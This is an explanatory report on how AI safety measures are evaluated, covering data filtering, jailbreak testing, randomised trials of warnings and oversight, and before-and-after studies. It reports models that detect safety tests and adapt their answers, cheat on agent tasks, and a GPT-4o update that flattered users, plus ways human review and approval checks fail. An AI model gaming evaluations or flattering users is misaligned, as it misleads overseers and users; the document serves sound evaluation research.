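*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering training data protects a model against attackers who train it further. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. To imitate an attack, they then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities from the filtering.

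An Anthropic experiment found a smaller effect on a different measure. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. This lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice test of the subject from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering cut the model's margin above chance by about a third. Even the unfiltered model knew little about the subject, so the experiment does not show how filtering would affect a much more capable model.

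The three results are hard to compare directly, but they fit the early evidence that filtering works best on complex scientific subjects. A model that never reads about a particular pathogen has few other ways to learn about it. Hacking draws on ordinary programming, which Moonshot deliberately did not filter out, and a capable model can probably work out much of the rest. Filtering is also limited in biology, where O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for instance through a search tool. An agent with internet access may therefore find online the information that its developer removed before training.

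Filtering gives legitimate users worse answers, but it doesn't produce over-refusal in the usual sense, because the model still answers as well as it can. Someone using Kimi K3.1 Pro to defend a network also gets the version that scores 81% rather than 90.5%, and may never learn that a better one existed.

### From the test to the live service

Paid testers have some disadvantages compared with real attackers and some advantages. They have a deadline and a fixed reward, and they usually lack the resources of a government or a criminal group. But they face no risk of arrest, and many are better at attacking language models than someone whose expertise is in explosives. A bounty for answers to harmless stand-in questions also can't show whether a real attacker could understand or use the answer to a harmful one.

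A safeguard may also change after it is tested. OpenAI had to adjust what its GPT-6.2 models refuse after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks get worse, according to the highlights of the system card discussed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). A system card is the document in which a company describes a model's tests and safeguards. In a separate assessment of capabilities, the system card puts both models at OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, so their resistance to jailbreaks matters a great deal. Because a newer model may be less resistant than the one before it, a provider has to repeat its attack tests for each version. It also has to repeat its over-refusal tests, since stricter refusals can block more attacks but also more legitimate requests.

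### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it has recognised the test. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) discusses this as a limit of the company's fixed tests. OpenAI's newer models can often detect that they are being tested and may give the answer the evaluator seems to expect, according to *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). OpenAI researchers had earlier found that reasoning about the test situation increased during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in o3 and later models.

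The research group Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also detect safety tests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Anthropic examined the internal states of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The share was 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

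In a forum post, cheema fairly objects to that figure because Anthropic gave little or no indication of how the model's choices changed. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests in a test, and awareness of the test shaped 43% of its responses. If the model would have complied in all of those cases in real use, the true refusal rate would be 55%. If awareness only made it less careful, the true rate could be 100%. Neither extreme is likely, but the 43% figure alone cannot narrow the range.

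Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they think someone is watching. The forum post *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, by researchers at the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, reports that newer downloadable models more often mention that they are being tested, and that this inflates measured safety.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in tests and in real use. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was about.

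Hsu and Arnesen then told the models that they were being evaluated, which made no significant difference to the scores. Naming the correct objective raised the scores substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered them. Scores therefore seem to depend more on how a model interprets the test's objective than on whether it recognises that it is being tested. This could explain why studies disagree about the direction of the error.

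A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 fits this explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious chance to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating from 34% to 7% of runs for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The line mentions behaviour, so it hints at the test's objective as well as revealing that there is a test. The comparison covers a single task, and peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative.

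None of these studies measured how well safeguards resist people seeking dangerous information, and the problem is probably smaller there. A separate filter that only sorts text has little opportunity to reason about whether it is being tested. A skilled human tester also writes messages much like a real attacker's, so the model has fewer clues. The model's own refusals are more exposed to the problem, particularly in automated tests that reuse a fixed list of questions. A model that recognises the list may refuse more than it otherwise would, or it may answer because it judges the exercise harmless.

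Evaluators cannot eliminate the problem of test awareness by discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did, and that OpenAI cautioned this was not necessarily good news. A model may have stopped noticing tests, or only stopped writing that it notices them. Anthropic's method of reading internal states can help distinguish these cases, but it requires access that outside testers rarely have.

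A model is less likely to detect a test that is realistic, for example one whose tools return plausible data, since inconsistencies can reveal that it is a test. For misuse safeguards, a provider can go further and have testers use ordinary accounts on the live service, with nothing in the system identifying them as testers. It can also compare refusal rates in the test with those for similar requests from real users. If the rates differ greatly, the test result needs correcting, up or down, before anyone relies on it.

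## Controlled experiments on warnings, usage limits and human oversight

Randomly assigning some people to receive a measure and others to go without it is the clearest way to test whether people notice, understand and act on a warning, or whether a doctor catches an AI's mistake. Attack tests cannot measure these behaviours.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a measure differ from those who don't. In August 2025 OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions, as 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) reported. If the company had let users switch the reminders on themselves, many of those who did so would already have been trying to cut down, and their use might have fallen anyway. With random assignment, the groups differ at the start only by chance, and in large groups those differences are small.

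To run such an experiment, a company first chooses the outcome it will track and the end date. It then assigns accounts to groups at random and shows the measure to perhaps 5% of users. If it already believes the measure works, it can randomise the order in which users receive it, so that nobody goes without it for long. At the end, it compares everyone assigned to receive the measure, including those who never saw it, with everyone who was not.

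Participants who never encounter the measure being tested dilute the result. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave chatbots hidden instructions to argue for or against a universal basic income. Over eight weeks, 40% of the people assigned to these chatbots never had a conversation that mentioned the subject. At that rate, an effect of 10 points among people who were exposed would appear as 6 points in the whole group, and researchers would need nearly three times as many participants to detect it. A company testing break reminders can reduce this problem by recording when users in both groups meet the conditions for a reminder and comparing them from then on.

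### Warnings and labels

A warning has to make people doubt an answer, check it and act on what they find. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the experiments on AI answers. Nearly all measure whether people relied on the answer, and few measure doubt directly. General warnings that the AI may be wrong had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the reviewed experiments, a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as often as those who saw no notice.

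A warning can also make people more cautious without improving their judgement. Bo and colleagues gave 400 people AI advice on logic problems and numerical estimates. They tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of the words with the greatest model uncertainty, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. According to Blanchard and colleagues, all three reduced over-reliance in at least some versions, but participants generally did not get better at separating good advice from bad. For example, if an AI gives 80 right answers out of 100 and a disclaimer leads people to reject one answer in ten at random, they will on average reject eight right answers and two wrong ones.

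Labels that identify AI as the author have a similar problem, because people can believe the label and still be persuaded. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. The experiment varied only what they were told about its author. Of the participants who saw a label naming an AI or a human expert, 92% believed it. The messages moved support for the policies by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points. The 95% confidence interval for that difference was about two points either way, so the result is consistent with the label removing at most about a fifth of the effect.

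Labels on pictures work somewhat better than labels on text. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, people who saw a label on a post with an AI-generated image believed its claims less, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. At the larger effect, about 60% of people who saw no label believed the post more than the average person who saw one. Stated willingness to share the post fell by only 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations. Labels probably matter more for pictures because a photograph is evidence only if the event took place in front of a camera, while the quality of an argument about importing medicines doesn't depend on who wrote it.

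Warnings seem to work better when they tell people where to look. Blanchard and colleagues cite an older experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people find its errors in three tasks. They also cite Kim and colleagues, who found that sources were associated with less reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

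A notice that appears under every reply can also become less effective through repetition. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes warning fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a message they see often. It also suggests that users may take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. An experiment that shows each person one warning in a single session cannot test either idea properly.

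The experiments therefore give good evidence that people can notice and believe a label, and mixed evidence that it changes what they do. They do not measure whether labels reduce harm. For example, a finding that people are less willing to share a fake picture does not show that fewer people are deceived by it.

### Delays, reminders and usage limits

The evidence on slowing people down is much more limited. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people do short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and with six deliberately awkward ones. One hid its reply after 15 seconds, another wrote only one sentence at a time, and a third made users draft their own answer first. All six increased workload, the time people took and their sense that the text was their own, but the effects on memory were less consistent.

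Participants adapted their work to each restriction, and the same restriction could help one person think but obstruct another. Chen and Gero had also tried long delays before replies, but dropped them because they seemed disproportionate to a short exchange and might feel like a punishment. Restrictions that annoy users can drive them to a chatbot with weaker safeguards.

Reminders have been tested for longer on phones, in a three-week randomised trial with 70 iPhone users (Mertens, 2026). Half of them received full-screen reminders when they opened social media apps, and could then quit or continue. Mertens concludes that the reminder app shows promise for people who want to control their own habits, and that its long-term effects need study. People who install an app to reach a goal they have set are much easier to help than people who do not want to stop talking to a chatbot.

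Other trials measure outcomes closer to harm but do not test usage limits. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, with the topic and format (voice or text) assigned at random. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared daily use of the companion app Replika with daily word games. Requiring people to chat for five minutes a day reveals little about how heavy users respond when they have to stop.

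These studies supply the questionnaires that a trial of usage limits would need. A provider could assign its heaviest users to a limit or to no limit, and measure dependence and loneliness after three months. It would also have to ask about other chatbots, because its own logs would show a drop in use even if a user had moved to a competitor. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) aimed to assign 200 people to each of six replies to a user's goodbye, including a plain farewell and messages taken from popular companion apps. A provider could run a quicker trial of break reminders in the same way, varying the wording and recording how long people stay.

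Studies of chatbots show that friction changes effort and working habits, but they have not yet tested whether reminders or limits reduce dependence or any other harm.

### Automation bias

Researchers have run many more experiments on human oversight, and the law relies on it heavily. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

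*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that the bias produces. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. Errors of omission are easier to overlook, since a reviewer who checks only the cases an AI has flagged will never see the ones it missed.

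Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, where flight crews followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves. In 2019, Green and Chen extended this work to courts by giving people pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the score did not make decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened racial disparities.

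In the best-known medical experiment, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

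Given these figures, it is dangerous to treat a human check as an independent layer. Suppose an AI misjudges 5 mammograms in every 100. A reader who is right 80% of the time whatever the AI suggests would leave one of those errors uncorrected, while an inexperienced reader from the experiment would leave four.

### What reviewers catch and miss

Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice, and the gap was 14 points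 after adjustment. Because only half the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably nearer 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on what a reviewer adds. Forty-six doctors answered dermatology questions, saw an AI's answer with its sources, and could then change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The study compared the same doctors before and after, without a control group, so some of the gain could have come from thinking again. However, in all 110 corrections the doctors switched to the AI's answer.

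The published counts also make it possible to work out how the doctors' final answers compared with the AI's own.

| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (644 answers) | 577 | 67 |
| AI wrong (92 answers) | 31 | 61 |

The doctors caught 31 of the AI's 92 errors but rejected 67 of its correct answers, leaving 128 errors after their review. Doctors working alone made 215. On these exam-style questions, doctors were much more accurate with the AI than without it, but less accurate than the AI alone. Their review could still have reduced harm if the 31 errors they caught were more dangerous than the 67 they introduced. To show that a human check makes its AI safer, a company has to compare the AI with and without the check, but most trials compare people with and without the AI.

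Doctors were less likely to catch the AI's errors when a source seemed to support them. When doctors had the right answer and the AI had the wrong one, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random, and some wrong answers may simply have been more convincing than others. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a citation makes advice easier to check. Explanations are no more dependable. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not correct the problem.

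Reviewers can also spot an error and still act on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with breast images, trainee doctors who had classified an image correctly still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of cases. Their classifications alone would not have revealed this.

### Workload and rare errors

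A check can fail from lack of time even where no AI is involved. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 debt cases that a Los Angeles court had decided against people who had not responded. Staff had spent an average of four minutes on each such case, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. The audit found that 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and that in 10% the sum was too high. The researchers' trained assistants took about 14 minutes per case.

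The effect of time pressure on automation bias is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments made with AI help, they switched from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right 29 times. The rate of right-to-wrong switches was about 7% with or without time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger under pressure. With so few switches, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in the rate.

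People who supervise AI agents face a similar burden, because many agents ask permission before each action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had switched to approving everything automatically, and in 31 the approval request did not make the action's effects clear. A provider that counts approvals as evidence of oversight would score such users highly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving, not necessarily trust in the agent.

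Accuracy also makes the reviewer's job harder. If an AI is wrong in one case in 200 and a reviewer sees 40 cases a day, the reviewer encounters about one error a week. Careful checking almost always confirms that the AI was right, so the reviewer has little reason to keep checking carefully. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) notes that human vigilance declines over a working day in any case. Chen and Gero cite an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which expert annotators given AI suggestions worked more than twice as fast but overlooked several rare, important concepts.

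Trials include many deliberate errors because rare ones are hard to study. Half the recommendations in the Pakistani trial could contain errors, and 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram experiment were wrong. If only one in 200 were wrong, researchers would need 20,000 reviews to observe 100 errors. Higher error rates reduce the number of reviews needed, but participants who notice several mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be at work, so the trials could understate the bias in everyday use.

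### When a human check helps

The case against human oversight is that it can make a system look safe while changing very little. A reviewer who has four minutes and tends to agree with the AI adds little more than a signature, but a company may release an AI because of that signature when it would otherwise have held it back. Agreement rates cannot show whether this is happening. In Utah's prescription renewal pilot, for example, the 91% agreement rate could mean that the AI made good decisions or that the physicians deferred to it.

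One remedy is to make the reviewer decide before seeing the AI's advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested this with 70 US doctors in *From Tool to Teammate*. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on written cases. Those who decided first scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion and 82% after, and chance could explain the difference between 82% and 85%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who decided first scored 8.9 points lower. The trial did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so it mainly shows that people do worse when they resist good advice, and is a weak test of whether deciding first protects against bad advice.

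Everett and colleagues also noticed a flaw in the procedure. Doctors who decided first pasted their answers into the AI together with the case, and the transcripts suggested that these answers influenced its supposedly independent analysis. A hospital that wants two separate opinions should send the AI only the case.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier work in which making people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice, or delaying the advice, reduced automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations did. But three such designs failed among 373 participants judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Whether or not it reduces bias, deciding first leaves a record of how often, and in which direction, the AI changed people's minds. The table above depends on such records.

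The clearest success was in the court study, for which Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and highlights the relevant passage in the case file. In a randomised trial, law students who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement than those who worked without it. For requirements that involve a long search through documents, errors fell by up to 62%. The citation pointed to the fact in dispute, such as the date of a last payment, so a reader could check it in seconds. A medical source is harder to use because it describes a disease in general, and the doctor still has to judge whether the patient has it.

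*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports evidence from real patients in MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites MASAI among trials in which AI cut radiologists' workload by up to 44%. Automation bias evidently did not cancel the benefit of giving radiologists AI support. But no scan was read by AI alone, so the trial does not establish how much the radiologists contributed.

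Doctors in ordinary practice may also defer to AI less than the experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepares cases for specialists. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's reports from the notes of doctors who had not, which is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the reports wholesale. The trial does not show how many errors in the reports the doctors would have caught, because measuring that requires errors the researchers know about.

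A human check seems worth having when the reviewer has time, can verify the advice against something other than the AI's own account, and has the authority to reject it. Without those conditions, a provider should assume the check adds little until a test with planted errors shows otherwise.

### Repetition, pay and rare harms

Most of these experiments last about an hour, while people use real systems for months. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes with repeated use. They divide the effect of having the measure all along into two parts: the immediate effect on someone who receives help for the first time, and the habituation effect, which is the further change after long use.

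Suppose a warning stops people from accepting 10 of every 100 wrong answers on the first day but only 3 after six weeks. The immediate effect is 10, the lasting effect is 3, and the difference of 7 is due to habituation. A one-session experiment would measure only the immediate effect.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people have the measure throughout, others never have it, and the rest start or stop at random dates. Researchers can then compare long-time users with people who received the measure in the same week. They can also compare people who have just lost it with those who never had it, to see whether using it changed their own skills. The more common method of switching AI help on and off for each decision can give misleading results, because what a doctor learns from the AI in one case affects how they handle the next case without it. The proposed design assumes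 that the algorithm stays the same, so a chatbot provider would have to withhold updates from participants during the trial.

Participants also differ from ordinary users because they know they are being studied, which may make them more careful, and their mistakes harm no patients, which may make them less careful. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on diagnostic support from language models comes from written cases or structured tasks, where all the relevant facts are already provided.

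Most serious harms are too rare to measure reliably in samples of this size. Even with 106,000 women, the Swedish trial found no statistically significant difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings, which were 12% less common with AI. If a chatbot contributed to serious harm in one user in 10,000 each month, and a warning halved that rate, a one-month trial would need about 470,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with hundreds of millions of users could enrol that many in a day, but it would still have to find out which of them had come to harm.

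## Before-and-after studies of deployed systems

Companies often release a safety update to all their users at about the same time, which leaves no control group. Drug regulators have the same problem when they send a warning to every doctor in a country. An evaluator can still compare the periods before and after the measure, but has to estimate what would have happened without it.

### Four designs

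The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module XVI Addendum II* (2024) describes four designs for this work:

- A cross-sectional study at a single date takes one measurement, for example of how many patients have had the blood test they need.
- A before-and-after comparison takes one measurement on each side of the start date.
- A time series takes many measurements on both sides, so the evaluator can see whether the figure was already changing.
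- A cohort study follows a group of people over time and records what they take and what happens to them.

The Agency regards time series as one of the more robust approaches and wants companies to consider it whenever feasible. A simple before-and-after comparison ignores any existing trend, so evaluators can credit the measure with an improvement that would have happened anyway. A single measurement is weaker still, because evaluators can compare it only with a reference value, such as a figure from earlier research. For many AI measures, a single measurement is the only option. If a provider releases a filter together with a new model, for example, nobody has used that model without the filter, so evaluators have no earlier period to compare.

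A cohort study can measure harm more directly. A provider could follow teenagers whose parents have linked accounts and those whose parents have not, and compare their mental health after a year. But parents who set up such controls probably differ from those who don't, and some do it because their child is already having problems. The evaluator would have to adjust for the teenagers' earlier health and chatbot use, and could still miss another important difference between the groups.

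### Separating a measure from a trend

Evaluators commonly fit a time series with this model:

rate = b0 + b1 · time + b2 · after + b3 · (time since the change × after) + error

Here *time* is the number of weeks since the first measurement, and *after* is 0 before the measure starts and 1 from then on. The coefficient b0 is the starting rate, and b1 is the weekly trend before the measure. b2 is the sudden change when the measure starts, and b3 is the change in the weekly trend from that point. The error is the variation the model leaves unexplained.

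Suppose an AI service causes 100 harms per million uses in week 1, and the rate falls by 2 a week. A new filter starts in week 11, and in week 20 the rate is 50. The average for the first ten weeks was 91, so a before-and-after comparison shows a fall of 45%. But if the earlier trend had continued without the filter, the rate in week 20 would have been 62. The actual rate is only 19% lower than that.

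The week 20 rate of 50 is consistent with either an immediate or a gradual effect. The rate may have dropped by 12 in week 11 and then continued on its old slope (b2 = −12, b3 = 0), or it may have started to fall by an extra 1.33 a week (b2 = 0, b3 = −1.33). With 10 million uses a week, the immediate drop prevents 1,200 harms over the ten weeks and the gradual one 600. The rates for the weeks in between show which happened. A filter takes effect as soon as the provider switches it on, so a gradual fall would suggest another cause, such as users slowly learning what the service won't answer.

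All of this assumes that the old trend would have continued. In the example, that trend would reach zero in week 51, so it must flatten at some point, and the estimate becomes less reliable with every month that passes. The rate may also vary with the seasons, for instance if teenagers use the service more during school holidays. Rates in neighbouring weeks tend to be similar, because a news story that upsets people one week still upsets them the next. Twenty weekly figures then contain less information than twenty independent ones, and an evaluator who ignores this will be too confident.

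A control series helps separate the filter's effect from the effects of other events at the same time. Say the provider has not yet launched the filter in Canada by week 20, and the Canadian rate that week is 5 points below its earlier trend. Something other than the filter has reduced harm there. If it had the same effect elsewhere, the filter accounts for 7 of the 12 points, which is 11% of the expected rate. A control series is especially important when a provider updates its model every few weeks, because the provider may make a dozen other changes in the same month.

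### Valproate

Regulators have evaluated few risk minimisation measures as thoroughly as those for valproate, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. About 10% of children exposed to it in the womb have malformations, and 30–40% have developmental problems. In 2014 EU regulators advised that women who could become pregnant should take valproate only if other treatments had failed, and had the manufacturers send letters and guides to doctors.

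Valproate's manufacturers ran their own before-and-after study in five countries, reported by Toussi, Shlaen and colleagues (2020) in *Effectiveness of risk minimisation measures for valproate*. The researchers counted the measures as successful if a larger share of patients starting valproate had tried another drug first. That share rose from 66.4% to 72.4% in the UK and from 81.1% to 84.5% in Sweden, stayed the same in Germany and Spain, and fell from 48.7% to 40.6% in France. They concluded that the measures had a limited effect.

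Even the British improvement is doubtful. Members of the same group later fitted a time series to the UK data and found no significant change in level or trend, as Abtahi, Pajouheshnia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Impact of 2018 EU Risk Minimisation Measures and Revised Pregnancy Prevention Programme*.

The pregnancy figures are also hard to interpret. Toussi and colleagues report that in the UK, pregnancies exposed to valproate fell by 36%, from 16.9 to 10.9 per 1,000 person-years. But all pregnancies among the women in the study fell by 34%, so the share exposed to the drug hardly changed. More women may have followed the advice to use contraception, which was one of the aims, but the study had no control group that could rule out other explanations.

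In 2018 regulators added a pregnancy prevention programme, under which women who could become pregnant were to take valproate only with effective contraception, pregnancy tests, counselling and a yearly review by a specialist. Abtahi and colleagues evaluated the programme using the health records of 9.7 million women and girls in five countries or regions, of whom 69,533 had used valproate. Use fell by 7.7% in Tuscany, 11.3% in Spain and 5.9% in the UK, compared with the level expected from the earlier trend. A fall of about 3% in the Netherlands could have been chance, and Denmark had too few months of data after the change for this analysis. The number of women starting the drug did not change significantly anywhere. In every country with usable records, fewer than a quarter of prescriptions coincided with a period of recorded contraception.

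Pregnancies during treatment became rarer in three of the four places with data. In Tuscany, for example, they fell from 0.70 to 0.27 per 1,000 users. In the UK the rate rose from 1.13 to 5.07, but Abtahi and colleagues suspect that the rise is not real, because many medical practices had left the UK database. Their counts support this suspicion. The database recorded about two such pregnancies a month before and after the programme, while the number of users implied by the rates fell by more than three-quarters. An AI provider that loses track of part of its traffic could produce the same false alarm.

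The UK then introduced a stricter rule in 2023, requiring two specialists to agree before a patient under 55 starts valproate. The number of women receiving the drug was growing by about 13 a month before the rule and fell by 72 a month afterwards, according to King's College London. In the model, b1 is 13, b3 is −85 and b2 is close to zero because there was no sudden drop. Prescriptions of two other epilepsy drugs, lamotrigine and levetiracetam, did not change, so a general shift in epilepsy prescribing is an unlikely explanation. The study used data from about 8,000 general practices, according to Pulse's *Stricter valproate rules have significantly cut prescribing*. The study's lead author, James Galloway, wants further research on whether the rule harms patients whose seizures valproate controls well.

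These studies cover about a decade. The clearest effect came from a control tool rather than from information. Outsiders could carry out the studies because health services hold the records.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the problem, and on Monday began returning all users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

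OpenAI did not publish the rate of flattering replies for the days before, during or after the update. Outsiders therefore know when and why the company acted, but not how much difference the rollback made or how much the Sunday fix had already achieved. With those rates, the rollback should have been easy to evaluate, because its date is known, its effect is immediate and the old version returns. The rate should have risen and fallen again within a week. The European Medicines Agency accepts that evaluators can sometimes judge a change as large and sudden as a product withdrawal without a regression model.

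The choice of outcome mattered more than the design. Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release tests included none for flattery, and it released the update. People tend to enjoy flattery, so user ratings can improve as flattery gets worse. A before-and-after study based on ratings might have made the rollback look like a mistake. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery to its release process.

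### One update, several sizes of improvement

OpenAI published far more about its October 2025 update for sensitive conversations. Besides the 65% fall in inadequate replies about severe mental health symptoms, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports results for self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The table shows how much inadequate replies fell in three kinds of comparison. The middle column is calculated from the published scores.

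| Subject | Real traffic, against the August GPT-5 | Automated test of hard cases, against the previous GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings of hard cases, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

For psychosis and mania, the improvement is 39% or 89%, depending on the cases, the earlier model used for comparison and who rates the responses. The clinicians' figures are the most independent of the three, but OpenAI recruited the clinicians, and they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

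The automated tests probably exaggerate the gain. OpenAI built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly, according to an addendum to the GPT-5 system card. Suppose two equally good models each fail on 10% of questions, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up only of questions that the first model failed, the first would score 0% and the second 90%. Real models share many of their failures, so the distortion is smaller, but it always favours the newer model.

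The figures from real traffic avoid that problem but have others. OpenAI gives the percentage by which inadequate replies fell, but not the share that were inadequate to begin with. If a million people a week write about suicide and each receives one relevant reply, a 65% fall could mean going from 100,000 inadequate replies to 35,000, or from 10,000 to 3,500. The company also says the fall for self-harm followed several safeguards as well as the new model, so nobody can credit it to the model alone. With one figure before and one after, readers cannot tell whether replies were already improving.

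OpenAI also warns that its definitions and tools will change, so later figures may not be comparable. In a time series, a change in measurement method looks the same as an effect of the risk minimisation measure. The provider can correct for this by keeping a sample of old conversations and rescoring it with each new tool, because any change in that sample's score comes from the tool.

Outsiders can test the current model with their own questions, but only OpenAI can examine users' conversations. In the valproate study by Abtahi and colleagues, each organisation ran the same publicly available program on its own records and sent only the results to a central team. Similarly, a chatbot company could run a program written by independent researchers and send them the results without showing them any private conversations. The researchers would have to trust the company to include all the relevant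 records, unless an auditor checked.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a smaller comparison of everyday replies written with and without the summaries that carry safety-relevant context between conversations. Users showed no meaningful preference between the two. This is useful evidence about a side effect, since a measure that makes ordinary conversations worse might drive people away, but OpenAI again did the testing itself.

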